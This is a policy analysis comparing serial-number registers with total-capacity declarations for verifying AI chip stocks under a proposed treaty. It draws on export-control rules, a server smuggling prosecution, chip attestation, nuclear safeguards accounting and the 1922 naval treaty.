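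Software can compile daily reports automatically by reading the serial numbers of working chips and listing any that have changed since the day before. Governments might still object that daily lists would give rivals a running record of a site's breakdowns and purchases.

All the numbers above assume that the register gives each chip's exact position, but Article V requires only a "location", which could mean the building. In that case, replacing a dead chip with a spare from the same site would not make the register wrong, because both chips are still in the building and the dead one cannot leave without 14 days' notice. An honest site's register, read together with its transfer notices, would then be almost current all the time.

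Inspectors could still check chips if declarations left out their exact positions. In the inspections that both Baker and Shavit describe, the inspector names a serial number and the operator has to produce that chip. However, an operator who is allowed an hour to find the chip could use that time to fetch it from another site. A reasonable compromise might be to declare the building to the other parties and keep the exact positions in a log on site, where inspectors could consult it on arrival.

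### Replica servers with serial number stickers

Declaring chips by serial number assumes that a chip with a declared number is the chip that was declared. Critics can object that a serial number is only a label, which anyone can move to another chip.

An American criminal case shows what that might look like. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that many of the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes without the required licence. They put the value of the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone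 at $510 million or more. That would buy roughly 16,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16. The real number of chips was probably smaller, because a server's price covers more than its chips.

According to prosecutors, the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. They allegedly used some for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and reused some of those for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on the boxes and the dummy servers.

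Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the stickers were genuine. Patel (2026) reports an allegation in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the stickers came from real shipping documents. If so, an inspector comparing them with the manufacturer's list would have found that every number matched.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne also reports that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to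 March 2027. Prosecutors described Chang as a fugitive when they announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

The stickers were on boxes and servers. An inspector working from a list of chips would have had to open the replicas and look for eight GPUs with particular serial numbers, and an empty case would have been much less likely to pass that check. But Nvidia prints a number on each GPU too, and a forger who can copy a server can probably copy a circuit board well enough to fool an inspector who is checking numbers by eye.

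### Reading the identity from the chip itself

The usual reply to this objection is to read the serial number electronically from the chip. In the simplest version of this test, an inspector switches on the server and has its software display the serial numbers. A non-working replica fails even this version, but a more careful cheat could pass it, because the operator controls the computer that displays the serial numbers and could program it to show any number.

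Cryptography gives a stronger test. In outline, it works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and records the matching public key beside its serial number.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs that number with its secret key and returns the result.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the manufacturer's records.

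An old answer cannot be reused because the random number is new each time, and copying a chip's label does not help because the label does not contain the secret key. The register would need one more field, to hold the public key.

Much of the necessary hardware already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into each H100 during manufacture, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and a way for the chip to send reports that another processor can verify. Nvidia built these functions so that cloud customers could trust rented machines. According to the same paper, they were limited to one GPU at a time. That is a serious drawback for checking a training run on thousands of chips, but it matters little for checking identity, since an inspector can check the chips one by one.

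A correct answer proves that the genuine chip exists and is switched on, but not where it is. A fake server could pass the inspector's question over the internet to the real chip in another country and return its answer. An inspector standing in the hall can prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks first. From a distance, the inspector can time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres:

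300,000 km per second × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers at known places could check chips' locations worldwide, by timing their replies, for less than $1 million over several years. These checks can show that a chip is near a declared site, but not whether it is at that site or in a warehouse across town. A slow reply alone doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because ordinary networks are often slow.

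### Dead chips, stolen keys and old hardware

A dead chip cannot respond to queries, so someone who diverts a working H100 could leave a dead board in its place, put the missing chip's label on it, and report a failure.

The register offers some protection because it lists dead chips too. If the diverter uses dead chip B to stand in for working chip A, B will be missing from its registered location. To avoid that, the diverter needs a convincing counterfeit or a dead chip that was never registered, perhaps one that failed before the agreement began or came from the small lots that the draft leaves out. The rule against scrapping chips without oversight also matters because it cuts off the supply of dead chips that could pass for missing ones.

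Inspectors would still want to be able to identify a silent chip physically. Shavit notes that the serial number is often burned into the chip and readable both electronically and by eye. This mark is much harder to move than a sticker, but reading it may require removing the cooling hardware. For most repairs, the mark could be read at the vendor's depot, where technicians open the module anyway.

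Someone could also extract a chip's key. Shavit accepts that a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage, since most such attacks leave marks. An owner who extracted the key from a diverted H100 could build a fake that passes the electronic test. A government could plausibly do this for a few chips to gain time, but faking thousands would be slow, and any inspector who looked closely at one might uncover the whole scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between today's commercial protections and ones that could withstand a state as substantial but shrinking.

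An inspector checking a chip's keys has to trust the records of the manufacturer that issued them, and for most of the world's AI chips that manufacturer is American. Chinese officials might suspect that Nvidia could give Washington a second set of valid keys, and American officials would have the same suspicion about Huawei. Shavit recommends open designs for the security hardware, which other countries could examine for hidden weaknesses. But an open design does not prove that a factory never kept a second copy of a key.

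Older chips without suitable security hardware will become less of a problem as they wear out and lose importance. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on labels, paperwork and surveillance cameras to check them. A register could mark these chips so that inspectors know which ones to examine by hand.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for the chips it exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have gone somewhere they should not. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that includes this one (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026; Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had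 already agreed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill, but as of December 4 they had not released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves open how exported chips would be checked. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for them, and periodic on-site audits or inventories would qualify, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

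An inventory could account for every chip by serial number, while a company's statement could be just a letter confirming that 5,000 chips are still in Malaysia. In either case the information would go to one government and cover only exported chips. Either could provide methods and experience for a treaty register but could not replace one, because China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States.

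The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its later conduct fits Foster's account. Faisal reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States who rent out computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This shows that tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but tracking chips whose owners want to hide them is harder.

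Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the "periodic" audits in the March text need not be random or unannounced, and an operator who knows the date can prepare. In the server case, prosecutors say that Sun and the broker unpacked the replicas, changed the stickers and repacked them before the Commerce Department's inspector arrived. That would have been much harder without knowing that an inspection was coming.

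## Declaring the total FLOP/s of a site

A capacity declaration avoids wrong serial numbers by leaving serial numbers out. The state multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's speed, adds up the results and files one total for each site. Replacing a dead H100 with a working one makes an entry in a serial number register wrong but doesn't change the total. The parties have to agree on a definition of a chip's "speed", because the term has several possible meanings.

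### Five totals for one site

The example site's total is 100,000 times the speed of one H100. That speed depends first of all on numerical precision and is about twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit figure in their draft treaty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates data centre capacity, uses the 8-bit figure because, as far as its researchers know, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

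Sparsity can double the figure again. Some chips can process arrays of numbers that contain many zeros twice as fast by skipping the zeros. Nvidia normally advertises the faster speed, but Epoch AI halves it because the shortcut doesn't apply to most uses.

All of these are rated speeds, which a chip reaches only under ideal conditions. A real training run might achieve 40% of them.

| Meaning of "speed" | Trillion operations per second for one H100 | Example site | Above 10^20? |
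|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, achieved in training (40%) | 396 | 0.40 × 10^20 | No |
| 16-bit, rated | 989 | 0.989 × 10^20 | No |
| 16-bit, rated with sparsity | 1,979 | 1.98 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, rated | 1,979 | 1.98 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, rated with sparsity | 3,958 | 3.96 × 10^20 | Yes |

The highest total is ten times the lowest, although the hardware is the same in every row. The last column matters because a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second. Whether a rule with that threshold covers the example site would depend only on how the drafters defined an operation.

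The parties also have to decide which chips to include. Counting only working chips would lower the total by 0.6% to 0.7% on an ordinary day, and the total would change from hour to hour. Counting all installed chips gives a steadier figure. The decision about spares matters more, because at 16-bit precision the example site is only about 1,100 H100s short of 10^20 FLOP/s. An operator who keeps 5,000 spares in addition to the 100,000 would cross the threshold by declaring them. The simplest rule is probably to count every chip on the premises at its rated speed, whether or not it works. This overstates what the site can do, but two honest officials would arrive at the same number.

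No definition of speed accounts for memory or networking. An H200 adds the same amount to a site's total as an H100, even though its extra memory makes it better at running large models. The total is also the same for 100,000 chips whether they sit in unconnected servers or on a fast network, although only the networked chips could train one large model together.

### Total Processing Performance

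TPP removes the largest of these ambiguities because it multiplies speed by bit length. The example site's TPP is about 1.582 billion at 16 bits and 1.583 billion at 8 bits, whereas its totals in FLOP/s differ by a factor of two.

TPP works this well only for chips that double their speed each time the bit length halves. Suppose a chip matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran no faster at 8. Its TPP would be 15,824 if calculated at 16 bits and half that at 8. Epoch AI would count it as half an H100-equivalent, while Scher and colleagues would count it as a whole one. A treaty could settle such cases by always using the highest value. It would also need to exclude sparsity explicitly, which would otherwise double the TPP of an H100.

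Regulators who use TPP also consider other chip specifications. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also state how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, how much memory is in its package and how much power it draws at top speed. A capacity declaration would include only TPP out of these five figures.

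Any single measure can also become outdated. American officials once rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", or CTP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that several departments concluded CTP had failed to keep up with new designs. CTP gave machines built from cheap, widely available processors the same rating as specialised ones that mattered more for national security, so the government replaced it. A treaty that defined capacity by the arithmetic chips do today would need a procedure for revising the definition. Each revision would change every declared total, even at sites where the hardware had stayed the same.

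### American rules that count capacity

The 2023 executive order was the closest US precedent for a capacity declaration. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes its central requirement, that anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second with internal networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, so the order took some account of networking.

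*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as evidence that governments can administer such reports, but points out that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rule it proposed in 2024 to implement the reporting.

That same month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used total capacity to set quotas for whole countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and says that a country could double it by giving the United States certain assurances. The example site would have exceeded the doubled quota of 1.58 billion TPP by about 150 H100s. The Trump administration announced in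 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But as of August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still required exporters to state the aggregate TPP on a licence application and to calculate it by adding up the TPP of each chip.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China limits the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of a product sent there to 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. The TPP per chip is the same in both totals, so counting chips would give the same answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for the number of units.

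The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and covers remote access, in which a customer rents computing power without holding the chips. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the government had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover rented computing power. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 758 H100s, or less than 1% of the example site.

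Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a threshold with two features that a treaty could borrow. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a unified whole. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator can cross it by renting existing chips to different customers.

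The provision on linked sites covers clusters that a threshold for each site would miss. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres across regions. If an operator divided the example site equally between two towns, each half would have 0.99 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Both would fall just below a threshold of 10^20, even if a fast link let them train one model together. Adding up a state's sites would still give the right national total.

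The January rule uses computing capacity to cap sales, and the November rule uses it to decide who needs a licence. Both uses differ from recording what each site holds. The rules provide a tested unit and some worked examples of thresholds, but little experience with totals that go out of date.

### How hardware changes affect the total

**Failure.** When one H100 dies, the example site loses 0.001% of its working capacity. If the declaration covers installed chips, the total doesn't change.

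When technicians replace a failed H100 with another H100, or with an H200, the site's total FLOP/s does not change. At the replacement rates assumed earlier, they would make 3,000 to 9,000 such swaps a year, and the state would not have to report any of them.

Replacing chips with a faster model gradually makes the declared total too low. If each new chip were 2.5 times as fast as the H100 it replaced, each swap would add 1.5 H100-equivalents. At 3,000 swaps a year, the declared total would be 1% too low after 81 days, though no single event would have looked like an upgrade.

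**Upgrade.** Replacing 40,000 H100s one for one with the faster model raises the total by 60%. The state has to correct only one number, whereas a register would need 40,000 entries closed and 40,000 opened. The declared total can also be badly wrong during the work. If technicians remove all the old chips first, capacity falls to 59.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s before it rises, and an inspector who arrived then would find 40% of the declared capacity missing. If the operator buys only 16,000 of the new chips, the final total is the same as before the upgrade, so the declaration is still correct although 40,000 H100s have left the building.

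If the operator sells the 40,000 old chips, 39.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s should leave the seller's total and appear in the buyers' totals. Officials could match the seller's decrease to the buyers' increases if one large sale were the only change. In practice, each party is also buying new hardware and retiring old hardware, and the totals show only the net result. If a site with 100,000 H100s sells 1,000 of them to another site of the same size, each total changes by 1%, which both governments might consider too small to report.

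### Checking the total

An inspector could check a declared total by looking at electricity use, by running a test program or by counting the chips.

Electricity is the least intrusive option, because an outsider can estimate it without entering the building. Epoch AI identifies cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates how much heat it can remove, and works back to the power of the computers and then to the chips:

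number of chips = power of the computers ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

The overhead covers everything in the hall besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Where Epoch AI lacks a data sheet for the server, it uses a factor of 1.74, based on a recent Nvidia rack. At 700 watts per H100, the example site's computers would then draw about 122 megawatts, or 146 with cooling and other losses at a large cloud company. The earlier rule of thumb, 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, gives only 100 megawatts. An inspector who measured 146 megawatts and applied that rule would report 146,000 chips instead of 100,000.

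Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the example site, that means a range of 71,000 to 140,000 H100s, with a larger error one time in five. Having several sources helps. Six estimates for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Errors can also be much larger. When Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for the building. Standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no visible cooling fans.

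A meter inside the site would measure power far more accurately, but it would not identify the chips. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so sites with very different capacities could produce the same reading. A meter also cannot distinguish AI work from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and similar sensors to check that a site's declared computing adds up to the expected total. This requires predicting how fully a given program uses the chips and how much power it should draw, which they list as an open problem.

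Electricity can still be used to find gross errors, and outsiders are getting better at using it this way. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier estimated that 15% of chips had been traced to known buildings.

In a benchmark run, the operator loads a program that the inspectors chose, all the chips run it at once, and the inspectors record how many operations the chips complete. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a site of this size has an interruption every half hour, so a single hour-long job across the whole site would probably stop at least once. Running a separate copy on each server avoids this problem but leaves the network between servers untested.

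A site's measured speed will be below its rated speed, so inspectors need a reference figure from running the same test program on known hardware. They should also disconnect the site from outside networks, because an operator that wants to overstate its capacity could send part of the work to chips elsewhere. An operator trying to stay under a cap could instead slow its chips down during the test.

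The January export policy requires such a test on a smaller scale. Independent American laboratories must confirm the performance of every shipment to China, and they may do so by testing a representative sample that they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets no margin of error for these tests. A margin for a whole site would have to come from trial runs.

Counting is probably the most accurate check. The inspectors count the servers, open a random sample to confirm that each holds eight H100s, and multiply the number of chips by the rated speed. If they open 300 of the 12,500 servers and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the servers, holding some 1,000 chips, are wrong. Opening more servers would reduce that margin. The count includes idle and broken chips, which a meter or a benchmark would miss. It also shows the inspectors how many chips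 of each model the site has, which the government did not declare. A government that chose a capacity declaration to keep its mix of chips private might refuse this check and offer a less accurate one.

### Setting the tolerance band

No check will reproduce a declared total exactly, so the parties would have to agree in advance on a tolerance band, a range of differences that inspectors accept without further inquiry. The band should be wide enough to cover the differences that arise at honest sites from chips away for repair, small changes since the last declaration and errors in the check.

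The sensible way to set the band is to inspect sites that nobody suspects and see how far the results stray from the declared totals. Suppose these trials gave a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the parties inspected 200 sites four times a year. If the errors followed the usual bell curve, the choice would look like this:

| Band | H100s at the example site | False alarms in 800 inspections |
|---|---|---|
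| ±1% (two standard deviations) | 1,000 | 36 |
| ±1.5% (three standard deviations) | 1,500 | 2 |

Diplomats would have a strong reason to prefer the wider band, since each false alarm means accusing an honest state. The band has to be much wider when the check is less accurate. If the only evidence were a power estimate from satellite images, even a band that cleared honest sites just 80% of the time would have to accept a shortfall of 29%.

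The band also lets a state that knows inspectors will accept a 1% difference add 1,000 H100s to the example site, or remove 1,000, without declaring the change. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow in any training run. One percent of all 20.2 million frontier AI chips is 202,000, about as many as two example sites hold. Inspectors would have no grounds to object, because the parties agreed to ignore differences of that size.

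*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI hardware between rival states, describes the same dilemma for technical alarms in general. The threat of detection won't deter cheaters who can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but false accusations will soon wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For a capacity declaration, the steps might be a written explanation, then a benchmark, then a full count.

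Repeated inspections can narrow the band without causing more false alarms. Random errors partly cancel, so the average of four independent inspections has half the random error of one. A site that came out 0.9% short four times in a row would pass each inspection under the 1% band, but the average would be 3.6 standard deviations from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. Averaging doesn't remove an error with a lasting cause, such as a rated speed that is 1% too high for the site's chips. Inspectors could find such a cause by testing a few chips, and the state would only have to correct the rating once.

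### Is capacity what matters?

The case for declaring only totals is that the agreement's rules concern computing capacity and that hardware turnover leaves capacity nearly constant. If both claims are true, the argument goes, a total is enough, and a list of serial numbers records thousands of changes that don't matter.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues largely supports the first premise. It states its limits on training in operations and defines the clusters that need monitoring mostly by H100-equivalents. Both measures apply to chips of any make. Some of its other rules, such as bans on certain research into algorithms, have nothing to do with capacity. *A system overview* goes further and argues that aggregate figures for training operations reveal little about the rules that rival states might want, such as reporting every model during training, approving AI systems before use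 and forbidding particular uses.

These examples weaken the first premise, but they don't support declaring serial numbers, because a list of 100,000 chips gives no more information than a total about which model the chips are running. Custody rules, such as the draft's requirements for approved transfers and certified destruction, do support serial numbers, because a site's total cannot show whether anyone followed those rules for a particular chip. The first premise therefore holds for an agreement that only caps capacity, but not for one like the draft, which also controls where the chips go.

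The second premise is true of failures and ordinary repairs, which cause most of a register's day-to-day paperwork. It isn't true of upgrades, which could raise the example site's total by 60% within weeks, or of growing companies. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, puts SpaceXAI's eventual total at nearly 1.44 million, which implies about 780,000 before the expansion. Even if the company spread the additions over a full year, it would install about 163,000 GPUs every 90 days. After the first 90 days, a declaration filed at the start would be 17% below the true total, and further below if the new chips were faster than the old ones. An agreement that restricted AI development would presumably slow this growth, but it would have to start from sites that are growing now.

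Supporters of capacity declarations could make the weaker claim that honest changes are mostly either too small to matter or large enough that the operator plans them months ahead, and that a state can report the large ones as they happen. The agreement could require the state to declare a new total whenever a site's capacity changed by more than 1%, without waiting for the next quarterly update. Like-for-like repairs would never trigger such a report, and an ordinary upgrade would trigger one or two. An operator who removed old chips and added new ones of equal capacity at the same pace would never trigger one.

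## What nuclear safeguards and arms treaties show about counting items and counting totals

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with both kinds of declaration, often for the same material. Fuel arrives at a reactor as assemblies, bundles of metal rods that stay in one piece, so inspectors can count and identify them. If the owner later sends the used fuel to a reprocessing plant, workers chop it up and dissolve it in acid to recover the plutonium. Inspectors can't count the resulting liquid, so they rely on weights and samples instead.

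The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out these inspections, has different rules for item facilities and bulk handling facilities. Its glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022) defines an item facility as one where all the nuclear material is in separate items that stay intact during their stay. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Bulk handling facilities, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, work with loose material.

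### Material unaccounted for

Both kinds of facility keep the same sort of account. At each stocktaking the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock according to the books, and the closing stock is what people find. At an item facility MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating, even if the cause is only a bookkeeping mistake. At a bulk facility some difference is normal, because measurements are inexact and material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each type of plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. The last column below applies the same percentages to the example site.

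| Type of plant | Expected error (one standard deviation) | Same error at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 200 H100s |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 500 H100s |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 1,000 H100s |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 4,000 H100s |
| Waste storage | 25% | 25,000 H100s |

A chip site is an item facility. Suppose the example site starts a quarter with 100,000 H100s, receives 740 replacements, removes 740 dead chips and counts 99,990 at the end. The MUF is (100,000 + 740 − 740) − 99,990 = 10 chips, and no measurement error can explain it. A count by model is enough to show that ten chips are missing. Serial numbers also show which ten, and they would reveal that somebody had swapped ten working chips for ten dead ones, which the count would miss.

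States that declare only capacity, and check it with a power meter or a benchmark, treat an item facility, where inspectors can count units, as a bulk facility, where they have to measure a total. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant, which is a bulk facility, accept an error of 1% because they have no better method, whereas inspectors at a chip site would accept it because the parties had agreed not to count the chips.

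The IAEA's bookkeeping rules also distinguish changes in inventory from corrections to the records. Each kind of change, such as decay, disposal as waste, and accidental loss or theft, has its own code. A correction is entered separately and must identify the earlier entry it corrects. A chip register could do the same. The operator would report a repair swap as a change and a mistyped serial number as a correction, and an unusual number of corrections from one site would give inspectors a reason to visit.

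Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can seal the core and skip the fuel inside at the next stocktaking. Seals on servers would be much less useful at the example site, where technicians would have to break some every day to replace 8 to 25 chips.

### Two long disputes at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating in 1977, but denied that anyone had removed any illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Dawn gave the amount extracted as 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was nearly 3% of the expected total. It was also more than 25 times the 8 kg that the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able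 to make a bomb.

Japan soon revised the figure. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that officials attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel casing and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

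The IAEA was less worried and remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It expected better measurements to bring the operator's figures into line with its own. But the agency had told Japanese authorities in 1998 that its samples of the liquid waste did not match the operator's declarations, and the government announced the shortfall only about five years later.

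A fuel factory at Tokai had a similar problem. Plutonium powder had been collecting in its equipment since the factory opened in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF was about 69 kg. Measurements of the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so they could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. Lyman reports that the operator refused until an advocacy group publicised the dispute. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

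Measuring more accurately at Tokai required shutting down or dismantling the plant. At a chip site, inspectors could resolve a 3% shortfall by counting the chips, most of which could keep running during the count. A government might still refuse, as the plant's operator did, but it could not blame the shortfall on the limits of measurement.

### The THORP leak

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the missing material really had leaked from a broken pipe. The pipe carried dissolved fuel to a hanging tank, where staff weighed it. After it broke, the liquid ran onto the floor of a sealed cell for at least eight months. By the time a camera inspection found the leak in April 2005, 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Livens and Bodel give these figures in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*; Lyman gives 190 kg of plutonium.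 None of the material left the building, and the company recovered all of it.

The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the accounts contained an early sign of the leak. In July and August 2004, the difference between the amount of material sent to the plant and the amount measured there was slightly outside the normal tolerance, but the accounting staff were not concerned. In March 2005 the difference was large, and they assumed it was a calculation error. A new calculation in April confirmed the loss. People at every level had believed that a modern plant could not lose so much material and that the paperwork must be wrong.

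The accounts still worked better than the safety equipment. A gauge meant to detect leaks gave more than 100 false alarms in nine months, and operators investigated two of them. But the accounting figures could take over a month to produce after each batch of work. Lyman points out that in 2001 the plant's owner and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described a faster system at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the owner's review stated that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

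Inspectors checking a capacity declaration could easily make the same mistake. With a tolerance band of 1%, a site that came out 1.1% short would look much like THORP in August 2004. If most such results are false alarms, inspectors will learn to expect an innocent explanation. A missing serial number is harder to dismiss as a calculation error, though a clerk could still have mistyped it.

The IAEA's standard goal is to detect the removal of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within one month, because a state could turn it into bomb parts in one to three weeks. By the same reasoning, the deadline for detecting missing chips should depend on how long it would take to use them for something forbidden. A thousand diverted H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, so a register that states update every 90 days would be too slow to catch this in time.

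Plutonium missing since the 1980s could still go into a bomb today, whereas chips that disappeared ten years ago would be much slower than current ones. The IAEA can keep its "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, but the parties to a chip agreement would have to revise theirs regularly, because faster chips and better algorithms both change how many missing chips matter.

### Battleships by name and by ton

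Warships, like chips, wear out and become obsolete, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted them both individually and by total tonnage. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names the 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that five powers could keep and gives the tonnage of each. It also caps the total tonnage of their replacements and limits each new ship to 35,000 tons.

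| Power | Ships named | Their tonnage | Cap on replacements (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |

Britain could keep ships whose total tonnage exceeded its cap because the list of names applied to the existing fleet and the cap applied to replacements. As larger new ships replaced old ones, the number of ships would fall while total tonnage stayed roughly the same. Similarly, the example site would have fewer chips but roughly the same computing capacity if its operator replaced 40,000 H100s with 16,000 faster chips.

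The treaty had a rule for nearly every kind of change:

- **Ageing.** A power could replace a ship 20 years after its completion. It had to tell the others which ship it was replacing, when it laid the new keel, and the size of the new ship.
- **Scrapping.** Work on disarming the old ship had to start by the time the new one was complete and finish within six months. Final scrapping had to follow within 18 months of the new ship's completion.
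- **Accidental loss.** A power could start building a replacement immediately, within its tonnage cap.
- **Rebuilding.** A ship could gain up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines. With few exceptions, its side armour and main guns had to stay as they were.
- **Sale.** No power could transfer a warship to a foreign navy.

The rule on accidental loss was generous, but the sinking of a battleship was much harder to fake than the failure of a chip. The ban on sales avoided having to track ships from one navy to another. A similar ban on selling used chips would be expensive for their owners, who would have to destroy working hardware.

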